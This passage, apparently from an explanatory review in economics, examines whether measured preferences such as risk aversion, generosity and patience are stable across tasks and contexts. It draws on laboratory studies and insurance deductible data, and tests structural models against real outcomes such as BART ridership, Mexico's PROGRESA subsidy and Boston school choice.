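Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main problem, because reliability explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. It mattered much more whether both measures were of the same type and about the same area of life. This is good evidence about why some pairs agree better than others, but weaker evidence about the average level of agreement, because if all tasks were equally noisy, noise would reduce every correlation between them without explaining why some correlations are higher than others.

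Measuring everyone twice makes a better correction possible. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed this method and tried it on surveys of Caltech students. Suppose that people do two versions of task A and two versions of task B. Each version of A has a correlation with each version of B, which makes four in all. The corrected correlation is

average of the four ÷ √(correlation between the two A's × correlation between the two B's)

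If the two A measures correlate at 0.5, the two B measures correlate at 0.6, and the four correlations between an A measure and a B measure average 0.3, then the corrected correlation is about 0.55. For the students' risk tasks, the corrected correlations were substantially larger than the raw ones.

The correction assumes that the noise in one version is unrelated to the noise in the other. If Ann misreads price lists the same way both times, the correction counts her error as part of her preference.

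### Two attitudes to risk

In *Econographics*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. They measured 21 kinds of behaviour, nine of them about risk and uncertainty, and repeated many of the measurements to correct for noise.

With the noise reduced, some of the risk measures agreed well, but they fell into two largely independent groups. One group contained the prices at which people would sell a lottery ticket and the sure sums they considered as good as various lotteries. The other contained the prices at which people would buy a ticket and tasks in which they matched one lottery to another.

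Suppose Ann would sell a ticket for the coin toss at $55 but would pay only $35 to buy one. If we treat each price as the value of the toss, her coefficient is about −0.16 as a seller and 0.34 as a buyer. Chapman and colleagues found that people's rank as sellers only weakly predicts their rank as buyers, so we can't correct for the gap by adjusting everyone's coefficient by the same amount. This may partly explain why Isaac and James's auction and selling task gave conflicting results.

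Noise explains some of the disagreement, but a single utility curve for money doesn't explain the rest. Chapman and colleagues say no existing theory accounts for the whole pattern. Reference points, as in prospect theory, seem to matter for the difference between buying and selling, but the common theories of reference points also made predictions that failed.

### Choices and prices can differ without unstable preferences

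Lichtenstein and Slovic took the difference between choices and prices as evidence that people construct preferences on the spot. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that stable preferences can also produce such a difference.

A group's choices and prices can favour different lotteries even when nobody's preference changes and each person is more likely than not to express that preference correctly in each task. Suppose half of a group truly prefers a safe lottery to a risky one. These people choose the safe lottery 95 per cent of the time, but they find pricing hard, so they price it higher only 55 per cent of the time. The other half truly prefers the risky lottery. They choose the safe one 45 per cent of the time and price it higher 5 per cent of the time. Overall, the group chooses the safe lottery 70 per cent of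 the time but prices it higher only 30 per cent of the time.

O'Donoghue and colleagues re-examined 323 earlier experiments and 424 from two recent papers. In 70 to 80 per cent of them, people looked more cautious when they chose than when they gave valuations. But even under their strongest assumptions about noise, the researchers could rule out stable preferences in only 20 per cent of the earlier experiments and 12 per cent of the recent ones.

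This is weak support for stability, because the test has so little power that even a difference as large as that between 70 and 30 per cent can pass it. The more recent experiments recorded choices and valuations from the same people, which allowed a stricter test that also assumes that preferences and noise follow bell curves. This test rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments, although a rejection could mean that the bell curves are wrong and not that preferences are unstable. The direction of the difference depended on the lottery. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when they compared a sure sum with a lottery that had two outcomes, but more cautious in their valuations when the lottery had three. An economist who wanted to correct for the difference would therefore need to know the kind of lottery as well as whether the question asked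 for a choice or a price.

### Predicting one kind of choice from the others

Correlations between pairs of tasks may understate what we can learn from a whole set of them. In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tried to predict the row on which each of Chapman and colleagues' 1,000 adults switched from one option to the other in each of 26 price lists. The lists covered eight domains, including lotteries with known odds, losses, delayed payments, and sharing money with someone else.

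Aguiar used TabFM, a Google AI model trained on artificial tables to fill in missing entries. In the main test, Aguiar hid all of a person's answers in one domain and gave TabFM their answers in the other seven, along with facts such as age and education. The table shows the results for 100 people set aside for this test.

| Forecast | Average error | Within two rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM | 3.54 rows | 50.0% |
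| Everyone switches at the median row | 4.29 rows | 40.5% |
| TabFM, with answers shuffled between people | 4.55 rows | 32.0% |

TabFM's error was 17 per cent lower than the median's. In the shuffled version, each list combined realistic answers from different people, so "Ann" might have Ben's answers about losses and Carla's about delays. TabFM then did worse than the median. So people's answers in some domains contain information about their answers in others. This information seems to come almost entirely from their choices, since removing the personal facts in a separate test made hardly any difference.

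For each list it had to predict, however, TabFM was also given 100 other people's answers to that list, along with their answers elsewhere. It could learn from these how answers about losses, for example, relate to answers about delays. When Aguiar removed all answers in the hidden domain, including other people's, the error was only about 1 per cent lower than the median's. A company that wanted to use this method for a new kind of choice would first need data from people who had already made that kind of choice.

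The most relevant result for utility theory comes from a further test. Aguiar took the numbers that TabFM computes internally for each person and list, and used one formula to turn them into an ideal point μ between 0 and 1. The utility of filling in the list in a particular way is then

−|s − μ|

where s is the share of rows on which the person takes the first option. On a ten-row list with μ at 0.6, taking the first option six times has the highest utility, and each row away from that costs 0.1. The formula for μ has the same weights in all eight domains.

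Aguiar fitted the weights to seven domains and predicted answers in the eighth. These predictions were within two rows of the answer 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the weights were fitted to all eight domains, 71 per cent for TabFM's own forecasts and 40 per cent for the median. By average error, the rule fitted without the target domain achieved 78 per cent of TabFM's improvement over the median.

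We can't compare the 63 per cent with the 50 per cent in the main test, because leaving a domain out of the fitting affected only the weights. TabFM still had the 100 other people's answers to the target list, and it also had the person's own answers to other lists in the same domain.

The utility function is also unusual. It ranks ways of filling in a list by how close they are to the switching point the formula predicts, so it is largely TabFM's forecast in another form. Using the same weights everywhere is a real restriction, and the forecasts could have failed. But we can't use the function to predict what Ann would pay for a new lottery, as we could with xᵃ. Aguiar says that extending it to new payoffs would require TabFM's internal description of the options to remain stable.

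### Generosity in games and in life

Researchers usually measure generosity with games such as the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger. Chapman and colleagues found that measures of altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity correlated with one another at 0.34 to 0.86. Correlations between risk tasks are usually much lower. But dislike of unequal payoffs, which several theories link to generosity, formed a separate group with caution in buying lottery tickets.

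Games can agree with one another without predicting behaviour outside the laboratory. In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and their own reports of past behaviour. The games explained both poorly. In later work with Xinghua Wang, Navarro-Martinez corrected for measurement noise and found stronger links, so part of the original failure came from imprecise measurement.

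A dictator game also removes many things that affect giving in everyday life. Ann may give half her money to a stranger in the laboratory, where she can't refuse to play, but cross the street to avoid a charity collector. A utility function fitted to her choices in the game wouldn't predict whether she crosses the street, because the game didn't include that option.

### Patience and later life

Chapman and colleagues had only one measure of patience, and it didn't fit neatly into any of their groups. Patience was also the main exception in Aguiar's data. When Aguiar hid each domain in turn for all 1,000 people, TabFM predicted the hidden answers with a lower average error than the median did in seven domains, but not for delayed payments. Most people gave similar answers about delayed payments, so the median was hard to improve on.

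Even so, a simple measure of patience can help predict how people fare later in life. In 2014, Bart Golsteyn, Hans Grönqvist and Lena Lindahl published a study of thousands of Swedish children who were asked at age 13 whether they would rather have 900 kronor now or 9,000 kronor in five years, a return of about 58 per cent a year for waiting. The researchers followed the children through official records for decades. Those who preferred the money now did worse at school, had poorer health and earned less over their lives.

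This is evidence of a lasting difference between people, but the question may have measured more than patience. A child who doubted that an adult would pay in five years had a good reason to take the 900 kronor, and such doubts may be more common in families with less money. As with Lena's umbrella, we can't separate the belief from the preference using one answer. The answer helps predict who will earn more, but we can't use it to predict how much more people would save if a government raised the return on savings.

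## Do insurance choices reveal one attitude to risk?

A household that insures its home and its car has made several choices about the risk of losing real money, and its insurer has a record of each one. We can use these records to test whether a household's choices about one policy predict its choices about another.

### From a deductible to a coefficient

A deductible is the part of each loss that customers pay themselves. Ruth pays an extra $100 a year to cut the deductible on her home insurance from $1,000 to $500. Suppose she has a 4 per cent chance of making a claim this year and won't make more than one. The lower deductible then saves her an average of $20 (4 per cent of $500), so she pays five times what she can expect to save.

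We need a family of curves to get a risk-aversion coefficient from her choice. Studies of insurance often assume constant absolute risk aversion, which means the curve −e^(−rx). This is the exponential curve from Ann's coin toss in another form, with r in place of b. The coefficient r is −u″/u′, so its unit is "per dollar". We can't compare it directly with Ann's 0.24, which is −u″/u′ multiplied by the amount of money. The curve is convenient because its predictions don't depend on Ruth's wealth, which her insurer probably doesn't know.

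Ruth is just willing to pay the $100 if

0.04 · e^(1000r) + 0.96 = 0.04 · e^(600r) + 0.96 · e^(100r)

The left side of the equation represents the high deductible, with which she loses either $1,000 or nothing. The right side represents the low deductible, with which she loses either $600 or $100, including the extra premium. Solving for r gives about 0.00234.

But Ruth might have been willing to pay more than the $100 she paid, so her coefficient is at least 0.0023. An option she turned down gives an upper bound. If she could have cut the deductible further to $250 for another $60 and didn't, her coefficient is at most 0.0053. A choice from a menu of deductibles therefore gives a range of coefficients.

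The price of cover also has to vary for reasons unrelated to how cautious people are. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023), a study of car deductibles, points out that American regulators forbid insurers to depart from an approved rating plan, so an agent can't charge a customer more for seeming nervous. Cohen and Einav (2007), in *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, used a large set of car policies to estimate how attitudes to risk vary between customers, allowing for differences in how likely customers were to make a claim.

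### Rabin's calibration argument

A coefficient of 0.0023 implies that Ruth would refuse a coin toss that could lose her $300, however large the prize. Winning can lower e^(−rx) by at most 1, from 1 to 0, while losing $300 raises it by about 1.02, so the possible loss always outweighs the possible gain. Ann's exponential curve has the same problem, since a coin toss for $1,000 is worth $84 to her and one for a billion dollars would be worth about $85.

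The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that changing the curve doesn't solve this. Rabin showed that any utility curve for wealth that explains caution about small bets implies absurd caution about large ones. A simple version of the argument starts with someone who, however rich or poor, refuses a coin toss between losing $10 and winning $11. For this person, the next $11 adds less utility than the last $10 did. On a curve that flattens, a dollar at the top of this $21 range therefore adds at most 10/11 as much utility as a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of every further $21, so winning any sum at all is worth at most

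21 · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231

dollars, if we count each dollar at what it is worth to the person now. Losing $231 hurts at least that much, so this person would refuse to risk $231 on a coin toss even for a billion dollars.

The argument assumes that the person would refuse the small bet at any level of wealth, and that utility depends on total wealth. An economist could drop the second assumption and apply a separate curve to the gains and losses from each decision. But then a curve fitted to deductibles needn't apply to other choices, and we would have to test whether it does. Abandoning expected utility doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either, because *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to many rival theories.

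Ruth's caution isn't unusual. *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (Sydnor, 2010) found that most customers in a set of home insurance records paid far more for low deductibles than they were worth on average. The standard model could fit these choices only with implausibly large coefficients of risk aversion.

If Ruth has $100,000, multiplying her coefficient by her wealth gives about 234, on the same scale as Ann's 0.24. Other kinds of data give far smaller numbers. *Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) describes estimates between 0 and 2 from consumption and asset returns, and averages of 0.71 and 0.97 from how people's work responds to pay. These estimates don't all measure the same curve, since some concern spending in a month and others spending over a lifetime, but this can hardly account for a hundredfold difference.

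### Home and car policies

Suppose Ruth also has an 8 per cent chance of a claim on her car insurance, and refuses to pay $60 to cut the deductible from $1,000 to $500. The extra cover is worth $40 on average, and she would have bought it if her coefficient were above about 0.0006. But her choice of home policy implies a coefficient of at least 0.0023, so no single coefficient fits both choices.

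*Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?* (Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum, 2011) applies this kind of test to 702 households. Each household had chosen separate deductibles for its home, for collisions, and for other damage to its car. The researchers knew the full menu for each choice and estimated every household's claim rates from its characteristics and claims records. They assumed that households knew these rates and maximised expected utility, and that claims arrived at random at a constant average rate. They then checked whether each household's three ranges of coefficients overlapped.

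The ranges overlapped for only 23 per cent of households, compared with the 14 per cent expected if deductibles had been assigned at random. Like Ruth, many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. Barseghyan and colleagues concluded that risk aversion was not stable, and they got the same result under several other modelling assumptions.

### Six choices at Alcoa

In *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012), Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues asked instead whether people who take more risk than their coworkers in one area also take more in another. They studied 12,752 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company. In 2004 the employees chose health, prescription drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance, and decided how much of their 401(k) retirement contributions to put in low-risk funds. Within each kind of insurance, the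 options differed mainly in how much financial risk they left with the employee.

The table shows some of the correlations. The last column gives the share of employee pairs that would rank in the same order in both areas, based on the same bell-curve calculation as for the laboratory tasks.

| Two areas of choice | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.77 | 78% |
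| Health and prescription drugs | 0.55 | 69% |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.29 | 59% |
| Health and 401(k) | 0.06 | 52% |

Employees in poor health might want more of several kinds of insurance without being more cautious. But when Einav and colleagues controlled for predicted and actual claims, the average of all fifteen correlations fell only from 0.26 to 0.23. The already tiny correlations between disability insurance and 401(k) choices disappeared.

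People's choices across types of insurance might not correlate highly even if each person has a single fixed attitude to risk, because the options are few and their prices differ. Suppose dental insurance is so cheap that all but the boldest employee buy full cover, and disability insurance is so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. The correlation would be close to zero even though each employee's coefficient of risk aversion is the same in both areas.

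Einav and colleagues therefore compared how well an employee's choices could be predicted from their other choices and from personal facts such as age, sex and pay. The other five choices explained about 23 per cent of the variation in health insurance choices, while the personal facts explained about 4 per cent. Without the drug plan, the choice most closely related to health insurance, the other four explained 8 per cent. The insurance choices explained less than half of one per cent of the variation in 401(k) choices, and the personal facts about 4 per cent. So an insurer could learn something useful from a customer's other policies, but almost nothing from the customer's retirement account.

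The correlation between health insurance and 401(k) choices was slightly higher among employees who adjusted their investments during the year (0.08) than among the rest (0.05). Paying more attention may make people's choices better reflect their attitudes to risk, but a correlation of 0.08 is still very low.

### Why rank can be stable when level isn't

Einav and colleagues also looked for a single coefficient that could explain all six of an employee's choices. They multiplied the uninsured costs in each area by a factor λ that was the same for all employees. If λ is 0.5 for health insurance, everyone acts as if their medical bills will be half what the records imply. They then chose the λs that let as many employees as possible be described by one coefficient each.

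About 30 per cent of employees made choices that fitted a single attitude to risk. When the researchers set every adjustment λ to 1, the share fell to 8 per cent according to their table, or 5.3 per cent according to their text. Letting only the 401(k) adjustment vary raised it to 28 per cent.

This explains how the Alcoa results can be compatible with the earlier rejection of stability. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum required Ruth's coefficient to be the same for her home and her car, while Einav and colleagues allowed a shift shared by everyone. If all households were five times as cautious about their homes as about their cars, they would fail a test of whether their level of caution stays the same but pass a test of whether their ranking does, like Ann, Ben and Carla with their coin tosses and insurance.

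The 30 per cent is weaker evidence of a single attitude to risk than it seems, though. Across the five kinds of insurance alone, one coefficient per person fitted 38 per cent of employees, but 26 per cent had taken the safest option every time. With suitable adjustments, a high enough coefficient always fits such people. They may be very cautious or just tick the box for the most cover.

### Small losses and large ones

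A deductible puts a few hundred dollars at stake, while a limit on liability cover can put a household's savings at risk. In *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared households' deductibles for three kinds of property insurance with their limits for two kinds of liability insurance. Households tended to keep their rank in willingness to take risk when the stakes were of similar size, but not when the stakes were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain the change in rank.

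So even stability of rank has limits. An insurer could use Ruth's car deductible to guess whether she will want a lower home deductible than her neighbours, but shouldn't use it to guess how much liability cover she will want. Einav and colleagues similarly suggest that economists who need a coefficient for a model should consider taking it from a similar context rather than from a general consensus.

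Flood insurance choices seem to support a different conclusion about the level of risk aversion. *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes* examines the deductibles and coverage limits of more than 100,000 households. More than 94 per cent chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles, and 77 per cent bought enough cover to replace their home. The deductibles imply a median coefficient of 108 on Ann's scale, and the coverage limits require a coefficient of at least 112. Someone with $200,000 and a coefficient of 108 would refuse a coin toss that could lose them $1,300, however much they could win.

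The similar medians, 108 and 112, are only weak evidence of a stable attitude to risk. They could occur even if the households most cautious about one kind of loss were not the most cautious about the other. And since most households chose near the cautious end of both menus, many may just have accepted a standard policy.

*Economics of Property Insurance* (Jung and Jung, 2025) combines home insurance contracts with each property's disaster risk for millions of American households, far more than earlier data covered, and estimates risk aversion contract by contract. In its model, insurers set each contract's terms in response to the property's risk and the household's preferences. This explains more realistically where the options come from, but the estimated coefficients then depend on a theory of insurers as well as a theory of households. We also can't tell from home insurance alone whether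 a household's coefficient would fit its car policy.

### Wrong odds or extra weight

Ruth may not dislike risk at all. If she thought a claim was 20 per cent likely, she would expect the lower deductible to save her $100 a year, which is exactly what she pays for it. She might also overestimate the risk to her home and underestimate the risk to her car, which would look like two different attitudes to risk. As with Lena's umbrella, her choice alone doesn't separate her beliefs from her preferences.

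One way to check whether misjudged odds explain people's choices is to tell them the odds. Barseghyan, O'Donoghue and Xu did this in a 2015 online survey, with menus closely matched to those real households had faced. According to Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, the results had the same general pattern as the field data. Misjudged odds are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ruth might also know that the chance is 4 per cent and still give it more weight, as in prospect theory. This would explain the $100 as well as a curved utility function does, but a third deductible can help us distinguish the two. If she gives the claim a weight of 20 per cent and her utility rises in a straight line, she will pay up to $50 to cut the deductible from $500 to $250. If she uses the true 4 per cent and has a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.00234, she will pay up to $23. In 2013, Barseghyan,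 Molinari, O'Donoghue and Teitelbaum used menus with several deductibles in this way and found that households acted as if claims were much more likely than they were.

Preferences also look more stable when a model allows for such weights. Barseghyan and colleagues describe a 2016 study that could not reject stability for about five in six of the households whose choices fitted a model with probability weights. Those households also accounted for the correlations in rank between policies. This suggests that distorted probabilities can explain some of the apparent instability in the 2011 test. But a model with weights can fit more patterns of choice, so households can pass a stability test more easily, and the five-in-six figure excludes households whose choices the model couldn't fit.

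The Alcoa data are also hard to reconcile with any simple theory that people exaggerate risks. The best-fitting λs were about 0.5 for health and drug insurance and 0.4 for disability, so employees seemed to underestimate their likely costs. Of the five kinds of insurance, only dental had a λ above 1 (1.49). The safest health plan cost $1,017 more than the barest one but would have saved a typical employee about $1,416. Yet 17 per cent of employees chose the barest. Some of them may have underestimated their medical bills. Others may have known they were healthy, which the model couldn't account for because it treated employees in the same group as facing the same risks.

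### Old choices and unread menus

Perhaps Ruth chose the deductible on her home policy ten years ago and has kept it ever since. It would then reveal her attitude to risk at that time, if it reveals one at all, and the deductible on her newer car policy might reveal a different one.

Inertia strongly affects insurance choices. When Alcoa kept its health plans the same from 2004 to 2005, the correlation between employees' choices in the two years was 0.85 to 0.9. Between 2003 and 2004, when Alcoa replaced the plans and employees had to choose again, the correlation was 0.20. The same method gives about the same average correlation between different areas in 2004, so employees' ranks changed about as much between two menus for the same kind of insurance as between different kinds of insurance.

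Inertia probably doesn't explain the main Alcoa correlations, because most of the insurance choices were new in 2004. The average correlation also barely changed when Einav and colleagues excluded the roughly 11 per cent of employees whose insurance choices all matched the defaults, or when they looked only at new employees. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) similarly restricts its sample by when households bought their home and car policies, to reduce the influence of old renewals.

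Its main concern is that people may not consider every option. If Ruth never noticed the $1,000 deductible, her choice of $500 sets no lower bound on her coefficient. We learn only that she passed up the $250 deductible, so the coefficient is at most 0.0053. Her home and car policies might then fit the same low coefficient.

We lose a lot of precision when we don't know which options people considered. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) therefore estimates only a range for the average coefficient of risk aversion. For drivers with low insurance scores, the range is 0.0004 to 0.0032. Faced with a 10 per cent chance of losing $1,000, someone at the bottom of that range would pay $21 more than the average loss of $100 to avoid the risk, and someone at the top would pay $273 more.

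### When the menu changes

Which explanation is right can matter when the policies on offer change, though it might not matter to an insurer whose customers keep buying the same ones. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues give an example in which each household has a 5 per cent chance of losing $10,000, and half of all households would pay at least $1,500 for full insurance. One model explains this entirely by curved utility. In the other, people treat the 5 per cent chance as if it were 10 per cent, so less curvature is needed to explain their choices. Both models fit the demand for full insurance perfectly. If a regulator then requires a $2,500 deductible and the policy costs $1,300, the first model predicts that 54 per cent of households will buy it, and the second predicts 42 per cent.

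## Have fitted models predicted behaviour in new settings?

A regulator with two forecasts, one of 54 per cent and one of 42 per cent, can find out which is right by changing the policy and counting the buyers. Economists can rarely check their forecasts this way, but they have done so for a new railway, a school subsidy and a change in which schools families could apply to. All three forecasts were about group behaviour, which is easier to predict than individual behaviour.

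Suppose 600 of an insurer's 1,000 customers choose the low deductible this year. Next year, 150 of them become bolder and switch to the high deductible, while 150 of the others become more cautious and switch to the low one. A forecast that every customer would repeat their choice would be wrong about 300 people but exactly right about the total. Changes in individual preferences make a forecast of the total less accurate only if they don't cancel out. So the weak correlations between people's choices in different tasks don't rule out good forecasts for a population. But a good population forecast is also little evidence that any one person's preferences are stable.

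### A railway that hadn't opened

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway called BART. Planners mostly used gravity models, in which traffic between two districts rises with the number of people or jobs in each and falls with the travel time between them. These models are little help in predicting the use of a kind of transport that doesn't exist yet. Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine (2002) that his team instead surveyed individual travellers before the trains ran and fitted a model to their choices among the existing ways of getting to work. They then used it to predict what people would do once they could take BART, and interviewed the same travellers again in 1975.

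| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.1 points too high |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | 2.7 points too high |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | 1.2 points too high |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | 4.1 points too low |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of trips to work. Another article in Access Magazine reports that BART's own first forecast for 1975 was 258,500 riders, about twice the actual 131,400.

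McFadden admits that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons". It overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station, and so underestimated how many would drive or take a bus there. These errors roughly cancelled in the total for BART. A city that had used the same forecast to plan station car parks would have built too few spaces.

*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (Train, 1977) shows the errors more clearly in a related test. Train fitted a model to the travel choices of 771 workers before BART opened. The model scored each way of travelling using its cost, the minutes spent walking, waiting and riding, and facts such as how many cars the household had. According to the fitted weights, a minute of walking was as bad as losing 2.4 minutes' pay, and a minute on a bus was as bad as losing 0.9 minutes' pay.

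These weights weren't enough to calculate BART's utility, because people may like or dislike BART for reasons the model doesn't measure. Train assumed that these reasons affected the choice of BART just as they affected the choice of a bus reached the same way, on foot or by car. Train then applied the model to workers surveyed after BART opened.

| Way of reaching BART | Predicted share of workers | Actual share |
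|---|---|---|
| On foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| By bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| By car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

Train's forecast for BART was almost twice the true figure and only a little better than the official forecast. Train used the same kind of model as McFadden's team and also fitted it to Bay Area workers before the opening, so the team's forecast of 6.3 per cent seems to have depended on details of how they set up the model. Its nearly perfect match with the true figure is therefore weaker evidence for the method than it first appears.

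Train considered three possible causes of the error. One was the formula that turns scores into shares. It makes the ratio between two options' shares independent of the other options available, which causes trouble when some options are nearly the same. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city paints half its buses blue and a forecaster lists them as a new option with the same score, the formula predicts that two thirds of commuters will take a bus. Listing three ways of taking BART could inflate the forecast for public transport in the same way. Train therefore tried two models in which people first decide whether to use public transport and then pick a kind. The original model had overpredicted public transport by 37 per cent, and these models still overpredicted it by 35 and 22 per cent, so the formula was at most part of the problem.

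Another possibility was that people valued a minute on BART differently from a minute on a bus, but Train found no significant difference for time spent riding, waiting, changing or walking. People did avoid walking to BART for some reason the model didn't include, though the evidence for this is thin because only four people in the later sample walked there.

Some of the data were also wrong. To describe the 1975 bus network, the researchers started from a plan for 1980 and removed the bus lines that didn't exist yet. But they didn't lengthen the walks to the remaining stops, so the walks in the data were too short and the model predicted too many bus riders. A forecaster who saw only the final shares might have blamed this error on changing tastes.

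BART was also just one railway. According to the article with BART's own forecast, few later forecasts for rail systems in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were published and anyone could have used them. The planners may not have used those models, so this counts against the planners more than the models.

### A subsidy nobody had received

Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families to keep their children in school. The government introduced it at random in some villages and not others, so researchers could measure its effect by comparing the two groups. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) used the experiment to test a structural model of how parents decide how many children to have and how long to keep them in school.

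They fitted the model without using any data from after the programme began. As they explain in an earlier version, *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, the data came from comparison-group families and from families in the programme villages before payments started. None of these families had received a subsidy.

Researchers can learn how families would respond to a school subsidy from families who never had one, because children who go to school give up wages, and wages vary. Suppose Rosa's family has 1,000 pesos a month without her earnings, and she could earn 300. If a subsidy pays 100 for attending school, the family has 1,100 pesos if she goes to school and 1,300 if she works. A family with no subsidy has the same two options if it has 1,100 pesos without its daughter's earnings and she could earn 200. If the two families have the same tastes, they should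 make the same choice.

A family with income y, a child's wage w and a school subsidy s faces the same choice as a family with no subsidy, an income of y + s and a child's wage of w − s. A forecaster can therefore predict the effect of the subsidy from the choices of families that never received it. Todd and Wolpin's model is more complicated than this example because parents in it look ahead over many years.

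The reasoning depends on parents treating a peso from the programme like a peso of wages. They might not if the programme also persuades them that school matters, or if the money goes to a parent who spends it differently. The forecaster also has to know what children could earn.

Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predicted effects track the experimental results. This is a success for a fitted model, because naive extrapolation would have predicted no effect. Random assignment also makes the comparison unusually fair. If a bad harvest or a new road had changed school attendance, it would have done so in both groups of villages, so the difference between them would still have measured the programme's effect.

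Todd and Wolpin's model succeeded at predicting the effects of a new policy on much the same people, in the same villages and period, making the same kind of decision. They also used the model to forecast effects beyond the life of the experiment and to compare other possible subsidies. The experiment can't check those forecasts directly, so our confidence in them has to come from the model's success with the subsidy the government actually paid.

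In *Education Choices in Mexico* (2010), Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago fitted their structural model to villages with the programme as well as villages without it. They therefore could not use the programme's effect as a clean test of the model, but they could estimate from the data how parents respond to the subsidy instead of assuming that it works like wages.

### Forecasts published in advance

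Holding back data doesn't fully protect a test, because researchers might try several models and report the one that matches. Even a researcher who avoids looking at the results may have heard roughly what happened. Pathak and Shi (2018) avoided both problems in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* by publishing their forecasts before the behaviour took place.

Boston lets families rank public schools and assigns children using an algorithm that considers the rankings, priorities such as having a sibling at the school, and a lottery. Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families chose mostly from schools in their own zone. In 2014, it replaced the zones with a list of schools for each family, based on the family's address and the quality of nearby schools. For the average child applying to K1, an optional kindergarten year, the new plan removed sixteen schools from the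 available choices, added three and kept nine. The changes were similar for K2, the first compulsory year.

Pathak and Shi fitted a model like McFadden's to families' earlier rankings. It scored schools by distance, test scores, the presence of a sibling and other features, and some weights varied with family income and race. They also proposed a simple rival rule with no parameters to fit. It assumed that families first choose a school that the child or a sibling already attends, then consider any suitable language programme, then prefer schools in a higher quality tier, and finally pick the closest. The city's staff had used similar ideas. Pathak and Shi published their forecasts in January 2014, in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I*, before they had any of the new rankings.

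The forecasts covered three outcomes in each of 14 neighbourhoods: a child's chance of getting into a top-tier school if the family ranked those schools first, the distance to the assigned school, and the number of children left without a place. The table shows the root mean squared errors across the neighbourhoods. The last two columns show what the errors would have been if Pathak and Shi had known who was going to apply.

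| Outcome and grade | Rule | Fitted model | Rule, actual applicants | Fitted model, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a top-tier school, K1 | 26 points | 13 points | 22 points | 5 points |
| Chance of a top-tier school, K2 | 13 points | 15 points | 22 points | 12 points |
| Distance, K1 | 0.34 miles | 0.19 miles | 0.21 miles | 0.15 miles |
| Distance, K2 | 0.14 miles | 0.13 miles | 0.15 miles | 0.08 miles |
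| Children without a place, K1 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Children without a place, K2 | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 |

The fitted model clearly beat the rule for K1. For K2 it did slightly worse than the rule on two of the three outcomes. Pathak and Shi hadn't expected this, because the model had done better in a trial run on earlier years.

The prediction errors came mostly from the forecast of who would apply, which was separate from the estimates of what families wanted. Pathak and Shi predicted that 1,482 children already in the system would continue into K2, but 2,051 did. They expected 2,196 new applicants, but there were 1,875. They expected 31 per cent of K2 applicants to qualify for programmes for English learners, but only 15 per cent did after another office of the school system changed the qualifying test.

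With the correct list of applicants, the fitted model predicted better than the rule on every line of the table. The rule's forecast of K2 children's chances got worse. Its earlier forecast had been close partly because its error about how families choose had offset some of the error in the applicant list, much as two errors had offset each other in the BART forecast.

Pathak and Shi also combined families' actual choices with their own forecast of who would apply. For K1, the error in the number of children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast. Knowing exactly how families would choose would therefore not have reduced this error without a better forecast of who would apply.

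### Did preferences in Boston stay the same?

Refitting the model to the 2014 rankings did not improve its predictions, as it should have if families' tastes had changed. With the actual applicants, the error in K1 children's predicted chances of a top-tier school was 5 points with the old model and 7 with the refitted one. Pathak and Shi conclude that the model had captured stable parts of families' preferences.

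But between 2013 and 2014, the weight on distance grew by more than a third and the weight on having a sibling at the school by about a quarter. So stability of level failed for some of the model's parameters, while the forecasts made with them remained about as good as before. This is possible because the outcomes depend on all the weights together, as well as on the number of places and the lottery. Someone forecasting how many children will get a place can therefore tolerate changes that would matter a lot to someone studying how much parents dislike a long walk to school.

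The model was also much better at predicting groups than individuals. It predicted the wrong first choice for 54 per cent of K1 applicants, close to the rule's 59 per cent. But its error was about half the rule's when predicting each school's share of first choices in each neighbourhood. Matching the actual shares would mean moving 20 per cent of the predicted choices for the fitted model and 41 per cent for the rule. The rule predicts the same school for everyone in similar circumstances, while the fitted model allows for unexplained differences between them.

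In one respect the reform was an easy test. It removed many more schools than it added, and about nine in ten of the schools that families ranked in their top five had been open to them under the old plan. The forecasters therefore had plenty of data on how families felt about most of the schools they ranked highly, whereas McFadden had no data on how people felt about BART.

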